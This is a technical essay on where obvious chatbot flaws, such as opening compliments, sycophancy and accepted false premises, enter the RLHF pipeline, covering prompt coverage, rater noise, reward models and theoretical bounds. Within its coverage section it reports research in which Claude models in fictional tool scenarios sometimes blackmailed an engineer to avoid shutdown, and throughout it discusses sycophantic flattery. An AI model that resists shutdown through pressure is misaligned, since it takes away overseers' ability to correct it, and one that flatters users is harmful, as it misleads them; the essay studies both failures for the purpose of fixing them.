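# Where easily visible flaws enter the RLHF pipeline

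## The RLHF pipeline and what counts as an easily visible flaw

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Chatbot developers use it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. People compare answers the model has written, and a second model learns from their choices to give preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it above all with the style of modern chatbots, including their warmth and the way they lay out answers.

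Chatbots trained this way sometimes have faults that the people comparing responses would have marked down at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and that the company began to withdraw within days. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) discusses later models that kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Nobody needs expertise to notice either habit. A common explanation of why RLHF has worked, the evaluator-advantage account, is that humans can reliably judge the outputs of models less capable than themselves. If faults this plain get through, how much of the training process does that explanation cover?

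### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives about seven minutes for a soft yolk and eleven for a hard one. Another gives the same times but opens with "What a wonderful question!" The compliment is a small flaw that adds no information, and it is easy to follow through training because the two answers are otherwise identical. It is a mild form of sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

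Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or existing models, and trains the pretrained model to imitate those answers. Before fine-tuning, a language model only continues text. Lambert gave the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, answered the same prompt in two sentences. If many of the example answers used in fine-tuning open with a compliment, the model learns that habit before anyone compares its answers.

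The next step is sampling, in which the developer draws a set of prompts and has the fine-tuned model write two or more answers to each. From here on the model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. If the model writes two answers to the egg question, one, both or neither might include a compliment.

A rater, someone who compares or scores outputs to produce training data, then reads the answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a practical reason for using comparisons: people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The rater's choice becomes a preference label, which records which answer won but not why or by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human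 Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the missing preference strength as a limitation of this kind of feedback.

The labels train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model by removing the final output layer and adding one that produces a single number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

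P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. If raters preferred the plain egg answer to the flattering one in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting lead for the plain answer would be about one point.

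This formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score changes no probability, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The useful quantity is the reward gap, which is the score of the answer without the flaw minus the score of the same answer with it. A positive gap pushes the policy away from the compliment, a negative gap pushes it toward the compliment, and a gap of zero does neither.

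In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no direct part in this. The training objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy π generates for them. The reference policy π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, typically the fine-tuned one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical distance. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The positive number b determines how heavily the objective penalizes that distance.

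Developers include the KL penalty because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy trained only to maximize the score may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without the penalty often learned to produce nonsense. But the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the fine-tuned model, not whether the change was an improvement.

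The last stage is release review. OpenAI lists the checks it used in 2025: automated evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on sessions with internal experts, safety evaluations, and A/B tests in which a small number of users try the new model. This review doesn't change the model, but it determines whether a fault that survived training reaches the public. A model that compliments the user in every answer can pass if no evaluation measures this and the testers don't object to it. In practice, developers repeat feedback, reward modelling and optimization several times, so raters in one round compare answers from the policy that the previous round produced.

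### What makes a flaw easily visible

An easily visible flaw is a fault that an ordinary rater, shown the output and asked about it, would identify within the time normally allowed. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. They also cite work in which people overlooked security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. Neither kind of fault meets the definition. The compliment in the egg answer clearly does, because any rater asked whether the answer opens by praising the question could tell in a second.

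Some habits are borderline cases of easily visible flaws. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and much the same is true of one friendly word about a question. These habits become faults through repetition, which a rater looking at one pair of answers can't see. The rater will notice the goblin if asked to look for it, but may reasonably not consider it a problem.

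The definition is also hypothetical. It describes what a rater would find if someone showed them the output and asked about it, and perhaps nobody did that during real data collection. A rater may therefore miss a flaw they could have seen, or notice it and still give a label that doesn't penalize it. For example, a rater hurrying through forty comparisons might check the boiling times, pick an answer and miss the compliment. Another might notice the compliment and find it irritating, but still rightly choose that answer because the other one says to boil the egg for forty minutes. The second rater's label would then count in the compliment's favour.

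Flaws that the model is unable to avoid are a separate case. For example, a rater with a calculator will immediately spot a wrong answer to a multiplication problem, but if every sampled answer is wrong, the rater has no correct one to prefer. A fluent model is able to leave out a compliment, so compliments must persist for a different reason.

### Where the flaw can enter

Casper and colleagues provide the usual classification of RLHF's failures. They divide RLHF into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimization, and assign most of the known problems to one of the three. Feedback problems include the mistakes raters make through limited time, attention or care. Reward model problems include misgeneralization, where the reward model scores new answers wrongly even though its training labels were correct. The policy can also misgeneralize, behaving badly in use even though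 every reward in training was correct. A smaller group of problems arises from training the reward model and the policy together.

Casper and colleagues also mark each problem as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need something other than RLHF, though they call the distinction soft. They class raters' careless mistakes as tractable and both kinds of misgeneralization as fundamental. How easy a flaw is to see is therefore little guide to which kind of problem caused it. The same compliment might come from hurried raters or from a reward model that generalized wrongly from careful raters' feedback. Even if the cause is fundamental, a developer who knows about the compliment may be able to correct it by collecting labels that target it, but Casper and colleagues doubt that RLHF can eliminate such failures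 as a class.

Their scheme has no separate category for the choice of prompts and answers. They discuss it within feedback, under data quality, where they observe that examples should ideally resemble those the model will be given in use, with extra weight on cases that are hard for the reward model, and that the conversations developers actually collect are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution. For visible flaws, it helps to treat this choice as a separate stage. A rater who mislabels a pair has judged badly, but if the pair never reached a rater, nobody judged it, and neither higher pay nor clearer instructions would have changed the outcome. This matters for the evaluator-advantage account because skill at judging cannot explain what happens to answers that nobody judged.

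That makes four points of entry, and the compliment can come in at any of them:

1. Prompts and answers. Raters compared short factual answers, none of which opened with praise. Users later bring the model their poems and business plans, and there it gushes.
2. Labels. Flattering answers did reach the raters, but the labels do not count against the flattery.
3. Reward model. The labels do count against it, and the reward model still scores some new flattering answers higher, perhaps because it has tied high scores to a friendly tone.
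4. Policy optimization. The reward gap is positive, as it should be, and the trained policy keeps the compliment or uses it more.

A single flaw may have more than one of these causes. The list omits release review because any flaw that survives it must have started earlier.

### Reward signals in 2025 and 2026

The pipeline described so far is the textbook form, with one reward model trained on one set of human comparisons. In the 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a larger process called post-training. This process also includes instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, the answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds another form, reinforcement learning with rubrics, which extends training to open-ended tasks that have no single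 correct answer.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and a language model acting as verifier marks each criterion as met or not met. The marks combine into one score, which rises when the answer meets criteria with positive weights and avoids those with negative weights. A rubric for the egg question might give three points for a soft-yolk time, three for a hard-yolk time and minus one for opening with praise. If the last criterion is removed and the verifier is accurate, the reward gap between otherwise identical answers with and without the praise is exactly zero, even though the praise is just as easy to see.

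Developers also combine reward signals. OpenAI, for example, says its reinforcement learning rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. It says the weighting of these signals shapes the model's final behaviour, but gives no figures. As an invented example, suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals. One, trained on raters' comparisons, has a gap of +1 against the compliment. The other, trained on users' thumbs-up clicks, has a gap of −2, because users click more often on flattering answers. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total gap is +0.4 and training discourages the compliment. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total gap is −0.2 and training encourages it, even though the labels are the same. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its early assessment of the GPT-4o update, saying that changes including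 a new signal from user clicks had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check.

Technical reports on recent open models show that human judgment can be far removed from the policy's training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and AI verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, the developers used a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before grading it. Their model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new answer is better. They trained it on curated preference pairs with a loss of the same log-sigmoid form as the Bradley–Terry fit, so that part of the older pipeline is still recognizable.

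*GLM-5* (2026) combines hand-written rules, trained outcome reward models and generative reward models, on the grounds that each has different weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models give steady signals, but policies can exploit superficial patterns in them more easily. Generative reward models resist this better but give noisier scores.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping the conventional single-score reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers wrote rubric-guided training data and used the policy network itself as the grader, training it to judge and answer at the same time. They report highly robust scoring with only a minimal set of human annotations, though they are assessing their own system. Style is a concern because a network that tends to open with a compliment may also give such openings high scores,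 and there are few human labels to correct this.

Reward gaps can be defined for all of these systems, since each one gives an answer a numerical score. The systems differ in how a person's dislike of the compliment can affect that score. Someone may have written a criterion against the compliment, or labelled some of the pairs that trained the grader. The GLM-5 team also used answers written by human experts as anchors for style because, they say, optimizing on purely model-generated answers tends to drift towards recognizably "model-like" writing, which they describe as often verbose and formulaic.

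## Prompts and answers that raters never saw

Whether raters can mark down a flaw depends on coverage, the extent to which the prompts and answers used in training include those that occur in use. Coverage can fail because a whole type of prompt is missing, or because every answer the model wrote to a prompt has the flaw.

### Missing types of prompt

Suppose a type of prompt makes up a share p of a chatbot's traffic, and the developer draws n prompts at random from that traffic. Each draw misses the type with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability

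(1 − p)^n

If one conversation in 100,000 is a request for comments on a eulogy the user has written, a sample of 30,000 prompts has about a 74% chance of containing no such request. A service with a million conversations a day would still receive about ten of them daily. If the chatbot opens each reply with "What a wonderful eulogy!", users will find the flaw on the first day, even if no rater saw such a prompt.

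It takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of catching at least one eulogy, and one example isn't much to learn from. Rare types are also numerous. A thousand types this rare would together make up only 1% of traffic, and a sample of 30,000 would miss about 740 of them on average.

Samples of this size are realistic for early RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3. The company trained the reward model on 33,207 prompts, 26,584 written by customers and 6,623 by hired raters. For reinforcement learning, it used 31,144 customer prompts with no human labels.

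Each customer contributed five or six of these prompts on average, so the prompts were not independent draws, and each dataset came from roughly 5,000 customers. If only one customer in 100,000 sends a certain type of prompt, and sends nothing else, the effective number of draws is closer to 5,000 and the chance of missing that type rises to about 95%.

The sample was small and skewed. Customers had typed the prompts into a web page for trying out models, and the team left out data from customers' finished products. An automatic classifier marked about 96% of the data as English, and the researchers thought the real figure might be 99% or more. The median prompt was just over 60 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the longest was a little over 2,000. Raters skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, and they generally skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked.

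Some of these gaps are systematic, so drawing more prompts from the same source wouldn't close them. A dataset whose longest prompt has about 2,000 tokens, for example, has no 10,000-token conversations. The formula above is therefore a best case, because it assumes that training prompts come from the same source as the prompts users send.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that missing prompts caused at least one obvious flaw in InstructGPT, its acceptance of false premises. When they asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories, and that some experts thought eating a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state. They think few training prompts contained false premises and the model generalized poorly to them. Raters could have judged answers to such prompts, and the instructions for the final evaluations told them that an answer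 should refute a false premise rather than accept it. But the researchers give no count of false-premise prompts, so their explanation remains an informed guess.

For later systems, developers have published more about the kinds of data they use than about the number of prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the environments Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models to be harmless were chats without tools. Tools let a model act, for example by sending emails or running programs. In fictional test scenarios with tools, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, which a rater could object to without any expertise.

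The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other parts of training might have generalized badly, or the safety training might have had gaps where the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They now think the gaps are largely responsible, partly because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, which they would not expect if the rewards were the problem. They also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the existing chat environments, while leaving the user requests unchanged. This substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for those requests. Anthropic is diagnosing its own model, but the researchers tested the diagnosis by changing the data.

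Developers can write rare types of prompts themselves instead of relying on random draws to find them, but someone has to think of the type first. For example, 300 eulogy prompts would make up 1% of a 30,000-prompt dataset, a thousand times their share of traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes something similar for mental health, where the company drew up a taxonomy of warning signs with clinicians' input. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in such conversations by 65% in production traffic.

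### When every answer has the same flaw

Now suppose the egg question is in the data, but the model opens every answer to it with a compliment. Write the reward model's score for an answer as

r(A) = s(A) + w · f(A)

where f(A) is 1 if the answer contains the compliment and 0 if it doesn't, w is the number of points the reward model gives the compliment, and s(A) is the score for everything else. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores:

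r(A) − r(B) = s(A) − s(B) + w · (f(A) − f(B))

If both answers contain the compliment, the last bracket is zero and w drops out. Say the accurate answer has s = 3 and an answer with the wrong boiling times has s = 1. The predicted chance that the accurate one wins is 88% whether w is −5, 0 or +5. Training adjusts w according to the slope of log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is

(1 − sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))) · (f(winner) − f(loser))

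and this is also zero. The rater may have groaned at both compliments, but the label contains no trace of it. In this notation the reward gap is −w, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether the gap should be positive or negative.

In a real reward model, w isn't a separate number, because the same neural network parameters affect many features. Training on boiling times may therefore also nudge the score for compliments up or down. The effects of the two compliments also have to cancel exactly for the label to contain no information about them. They don't cancel exactly if one compliment is much more gushing than the other, or if a compliment looks worse on top of a wrong answer.

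Ranking more answers per prompt doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but if all nine open with a compliment, none of those pairs can show whether raters would prefer an answer without one. If just one answer lacks the compliment, eight of the pairs can. But if the model compliments the user 99% of the time and the answers are independent samples, all nine will contain the compliment in about 91% of rankings. At 99.9%, the figure is about 99%. Raters therefore get fewer chances to mark a habit down as it becomes more common.

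The same arithmetic applies to a flaw that the model almost never shows while raters are comparing answers. If reinforcement learning later leads the policy to produce that flaw, the reward model will have to score it after training on little or no feedback about it.

The rater needs an answer without the flaw. One way to get one is to sample more widely, for instance from several models or under different instructions. Casper and colleagues recommend choosing examples that are diverse, that come from deliberate attempts to make the model fail, or that the reward model scores with low confidence, although they warn that measures of a model's confidence can be unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues varied the instructions by adding guidance to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) when generating answers, then deleted the guidance before training on the answers.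 With the best guidance, the rate of misaligned behaviour in their tests fell to about 3%, compared with 15% when they only filtered the model's ordinary answers for good behaviour. They used the answers for supervised fine-tuning, but the same technique can produce answers without the flaw for raters to compare.

A person can also write an alternative answer or edit an existing one. Deleting "What a wonderful question!" from an egg answer takes a few seconds and creates a pair in which s(A) and s(B) are equal, so the label depends only on the compliment. Models can do some of this editing. In another of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote each training answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely. Removing this step raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%.

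Absolute ratings can also record a shared flaw, since a rater can give both egg answers two points out of seven. But a low rating doesn't show which flaw caused it. If all the answers to a prompt are flattering, training could lead a reward model to associate their low ratings with the prompt's difficulty instead. A yes-or-no question such as "Does the answer open by praising the user?" identifies the flaw. Ouyang and colleagues collected a quality rating from one to seven and eleven yes-or-no judgments about each answer, on matters such as made-up facts and harmful advice. None of the eleven concerned flattery, and they trained the reward model only on the comparisons.

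Training can't reinforce a plain answer that the policy never writes, even if the reward model scores plain answers higher by the right amount. A developer may therefore have to use the edited answers both to train the reward model and to fine-tune the policy, so that the policy starts to produce plain openings.

### Theoretical results on coverage

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out how far a developer's measurements can be from the truth. The developer measures the training objective on n prompts with K sampled answers each, using a learned reward model. The true objective uses the ideal reward and averages over all prompts in use. Tang and colleagues show that the difference between the two is at most the sum of three errors:

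- Sampling error comes from using a limited number of prompts and answers.
- Reward-shift error comes from the reward model's mistakes, multiplied by a factor that grows as the prompts and answers in use move away from those it was trained on.
- KL-clipping error comes from a common stabilizing trick, which caps the log ratio in the KL penalty at some threshold t. The cap changes the objective itself, so collecting more data doesn't remove this error.

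For a policy chosen before drawing the prompts, the sampling error is, with probability at least 1 − d, no more than

(1 + 2bt) · [√(log(4/d) / 2n) + √(log(4/d) / 2nK)]

where b is the weight on the KL penalty. The number of answers per prompt, K, appears only in the second square root. With 30,000 prompts and d = 0.05, the first square root is about 0.0085, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Sampling 100 answers to each prompt instead of one cuts the second from 0.0085 to 0.00085, but the first stays where it was. Extra answers can't make up for having too few prompts.

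If every answer takes the same amount of compute, the bound is lowest with one answer per prompt and as many prompts as the compute budget allows. If processing a new prompt takes more compute than generating an answer, the best number of answers per prompt, K, is the ratio of the two amounts raised to the power of two thirds. For example, if a prompt takes eight times as much compute as an answer, the best K is four.

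However, the bound is on an average, which rare failures barely change. Suppose the eulogy compliment reduces the reward from 1 to 0 on one prompt in 100,000. The average then falls by 0.00001, about 850 times less than the 0.0085 that remains even with unlimited answers per prompt. A chatbot could therefore satisfy the bound and still make this mistake on every eulogy.

For their theorem, Tang and colleagues assume that the n prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in use, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution is bounded. They also assume that this training distribution gives some probability to everything that can occur in use, and that the mismatch between training and use is finite. They split the mismatch into one factor for prompts and one for answers. If a type of prompt makes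 up 10% of use but 0.1% of the labelled distribution, and everything else is in proportion, the prompt factor is about 3.3, and it multiplies the bound on reward-shift error. As the labelled share approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. If the share is exactly zero, as with conversations too long for the dataset, the assumption that training covers everything in use fails and the theorem does not apply.

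Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, come closer to the problem of shared flaws. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. There is no learned reward model in their setting, because they assume that the true reward of each answer is available during training. Even so, the policy may not learn the right weights. The direction in which training pushes them is

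V · (true weights − current weights)

where V measures how much the features vary between the policy's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

Suppose accuracy and compliments vary independently. If half the answers are accurate, the entry for accuracy in V is 0.25. If every answer has a compliment, the entry for compliments is 0, and training never changes that weight. If 99% of answers have one, the entry is 0.0099, so training pushes on the weight about 25 times less than it would if half of them did. This is the same cancellation as in the Bradley–Terry model, but it happens in the policy's own training.

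Li and colleagues prove that when the features vary in every direction, enough prompts will identify the true weights with high probability. When the features don't, they call exact identification "mathematically impossible". But they prove that the policy's performance shortfall can still shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts would about halve it. The proof assumes that for any prompt and answer, the part of the features that training hasn't covered shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which means new prompts must hardly ever depend on something that never varied in training. If every training answer contained a compliment, this assumption would fail when new prompts let the policy choose between flattering and plain answers. Their experiments are simulations with up to 32 features, not tests on language models.

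### Long conversations in ChatGPT

Long conversations provide an example from a released product. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. Anyone who read that far and knew how ChatGPT should respond would see the problem.

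A coverage gap is a plausible explanation. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had argued that including long conversations makes feedback slower to collect or worse in quality, and that this tradeoff would tend to make RLHF less effective in long conversations. OpenAI's statement suggests a coverage gap but doesn't establish one, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of long conversations in its training data or state whether raters compared answers from late in them. Two other explanations would look the same to users. Raters might have labelled plenty of long conversations correctly, but the reward model then scored long texts badly. Or the rewards might have been right, but the policy still failed to apply its training after hundreds of messages.

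OpenAI's remedies don't show which stage failed either. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published a week later, announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which might help whichever stage had failed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training to recognize warning signs that build up over a conversation. In internal tests on difficult long conversations, OpenAI measured a 50% improvement in safe responses when the danger was suicide or self-harm, and a 16% improvement when the user might hurt someone else, though it gives no starting rates. New training data would fill a coverage gap but could also correct a reward model that had learned the wrong lesson, and OpenAI revised its written policies as part of the same work.

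### When models generalize from few prompts

Every training set leaves out most of what users will ask, but chatbots mostly cope. Almost all of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, yet it responded to a French prompt with a French story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece. It could also answer questions about code, another tiny part of the data. Ouyang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages, a flaw any speaker of those languages would spot immediately.

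Generalization seems to work best when the model already learned the skill in pretraining and the right behaviour is the same as on familiar prompts. For example, the model should carry out a French instruction just as it would an English one. The sock question is harder because the model has to reject the user's premise, whereas it should accept the premise of nearly every other prompt.

Suppose raters marked down the compliment in short factual answers and never saw a eulogy. The policy might learn to leave out compliments everywhere, or it might learn that factual answers should be plain while personal writing deserves warmth, since the labels fit both lessons equally well.

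Kutasov and colleagues provide evidence that a model can learn to behave well in situations missing from its training prompts, and that including similar situations may help only a little. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) that closely resembled their test scenarios and in which the AI always behaved well. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then tried 3 million tokens of ordinary chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These chats involved no tools and put the AI itself in no dilemma, but they worked as well as the best dataset of near-copies, which was 28 times larger and lowered the rate to about 1%. The researchers explain this by suggesting that answers that give good reasons teach more than answers that only show the right action.

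Absence from the data is therefore necessary but not sufficient for diagnosing poor coverage. If raters did see a flaw next to cleaner answers to the same kind of prompt, it must have survived for some other reason. But nearly every chatbot has thousands of gaps in its data and behaves well in most of them. To blame the missing eulogies, a developer would also want to know that adding comparisons of eulogy answers removes the compliment, and that adding the same number of comparisons on other subjects does not.

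## Labels that fail to record the flaw

When raters do see the compliment next to a plain answer, their labels may still fail to count against it. Take 100 comparisons between a plain answer to the egg question and one that opens with "What a wonderful question!", and say the plain answer wins 60 of them. At least four situations would produce that result:

- The raters slip. All of them would reject the compliment on careful reflection, but 40 of the 100 labels are mistakes by people who skimmed the answers or clicked the wrong button.
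- The raters disagree. Nobody makes a mistake, but 60% think the compliment is a flaw and 40% think it is good manners.
- The raters care more about something else. All of them dislike the compliment, but in 40 comparisons only the flattering answer has the right boiling times. In the other 60, both answers have them.
- The raters like the compliment. All of them enjoy it, but in 60 comparisons only the plain answer has the right boiling times. In the other 40, both answers have them.

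A preference label is a single bit, so it doesn't record why a rater chose a response. The tally is 60 to 40 whether the raters slipped, enjoy compliments, or disagree with one another. A reward model that had only the compliment to go on would learn the same reward gap in all three cases, ln(60/40) or about 0.41. That gap is too small if the raters slipped, and it has the wrong sign if they enjoy compliments. If they disagree, it is accurate for the group but not for any individual rater.

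If some raters chose an answer because its boiling time was correct, a reward model that also scores accuracy can still learn how raters judge the compliment from comparisons in which both answers were right. In those comparisons, raters who dislike the compliment will pick the plain answer, and raters who enjoy it will pick the flattering one. But accuracy scores can't distinguish raters who disagree about the compliment from raters who chose an answer by mistake. To tell them apart, a developer has to show the same pair to the same rater again. A careless rater will often change their label, while a rater with a firm opinion won't.

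Developers sometimes discard some of the raters' comparisons before training begins. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic chatbot whose raters marked how strongly they preferred one answer. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. If a rater found two egg answers equally useful and marked the plain one as very slightly better, the training data would not have included that comparison.

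### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. They called this poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

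The OpenAI figures measure how often raters agreed with each other, while the Anthropic figure measures how often raters agreed with the people who designed the task. Anthropic also largely let its raters decide what "helpful" meant and didn't select them for agreement with anyone. The gap between 73% and 63% therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's raters were more careless.

Human annotators also disagreed in more recent studies. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human agreement on 300 sampled pairs approached 80%. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers score 900 chatbot responses. It compared each person's scores with the average of the others' and found an alpha of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The tasks differ too much to reveal a trend. AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this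 is weak evidence of accuracy because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

A simple model converts agreement into an error rate. Assume that every comparison has a label that raters would settle on after careful thought, and that each rater independently departs from it with probability e. Random departures of this kind are label noise. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

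agreement = (1 − e)^2 + e^2

An agreement rate of 73% implies that raters make mistakes on about 16% of labels (e). If researchers and raters agree 63% of the time, e is about 25% if both groups made mistakes equally often, or 37% if the researchers made none.

For easily visible flaws, an error rate of 16% is probably too high. The model spreads errors evenly over all comparisons, whereas real disagreement is concentrated in close calls. The same 73% overall agreement would result if half the comparisons were toss-ups, on which two raters agree half the time, and the other half were clear, with each rater wrong on only 2% of them.

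As an attention check in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) planted answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the other answer over 97% of the time. When asked whether an answer contained a particular error, raters agreed more about refusals (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient) than about factual mistakes (0.64), which take more effort to check. A compliment is about as easy to spot as a refusal, but it does much less damage than an off-topic answer, so a rater who is only asked which answer is better may pay it less attention.

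### What random errors do to the reward gap

Now suppose that 95% of raters would reject the compliment on reflection, and that the two egg answers are otherwise identical. Without errors, the plain answer wins 95% of the comparisons and the reward gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If 16% of the labels flip at random, the plain answer wins

0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 80.6%

of the time, and the gap falls to ln(0.806/0.194), or 1.42. The noise has removed about half of the penalty. With an error rate of 2%, the gap would be 2.62.

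More generally, if p is the share of raters who would reject the compliment and q is the share of labels that do,

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) · (p − 0.5)

As long as e is below 50%, 1 − 2e is positive, so q stays on the same side of one half as p. Random noise can therefore shrink the penalty for a flaw almost to nothing, but it can't turn the penalty into a reward. More labels of the same quality make the estimate of the 1.42 gap more precise but don't restore the gap to 2.94. A developer who knows e can recover the original 95% by computing (0.806 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.32).

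Rater errors change the sign of the gap only if they lean in a consistent direction. Suppose half the raters are in a hurry. If they choose at random, the plain answer wins 72.5% of the time and the gap is 0.97. If the same raters instead pick whichever answer sounds friendlier, the plain answer wins 47.5% of the time and the gap is −0.10, which rewards compliments.

Raters have reasons to take the same shortcuts. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay per example, which encourages raters to cut corners, and that mistakes can be correlated across raters. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful", yet the raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Clicking on a link would have revealed the problem, but the researchers hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking. Links presumably make an answer look better supported, so raters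 who skipped the check would all have tended to make the same mistake.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested whether inconsistent ratings lean in one direction. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results count against treating inconsistency as noise that cancels out, but they don't prove that the consistent raters were right, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

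### When raters disagree about whether it is a flaw

The noise model assumes that a correct label exists, but there may not be one for many visible habits of chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why raters give conflicting labels and drew up a list of causes from 100 examples in each of two datasets. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more examples from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently.

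Raters disagreed about length, formatting, personal taste, and answers suited to users with different backgrounds and goals. They also disagreed about refusals, even when both answers were refusals and only the wording differed. Earlier work had found that preference labels favour longer answers on average, but individuals often wanted different amounts of detail. One rater may therefore see padding as an obvious flaw while another welcomes it as thoroughness. If a reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone, that score will be a compromise between these preferences.

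Raters may also interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it could mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean supportive might choose the flattering egg answer every time, so showing them the pair again wouldn't reveal a problem.

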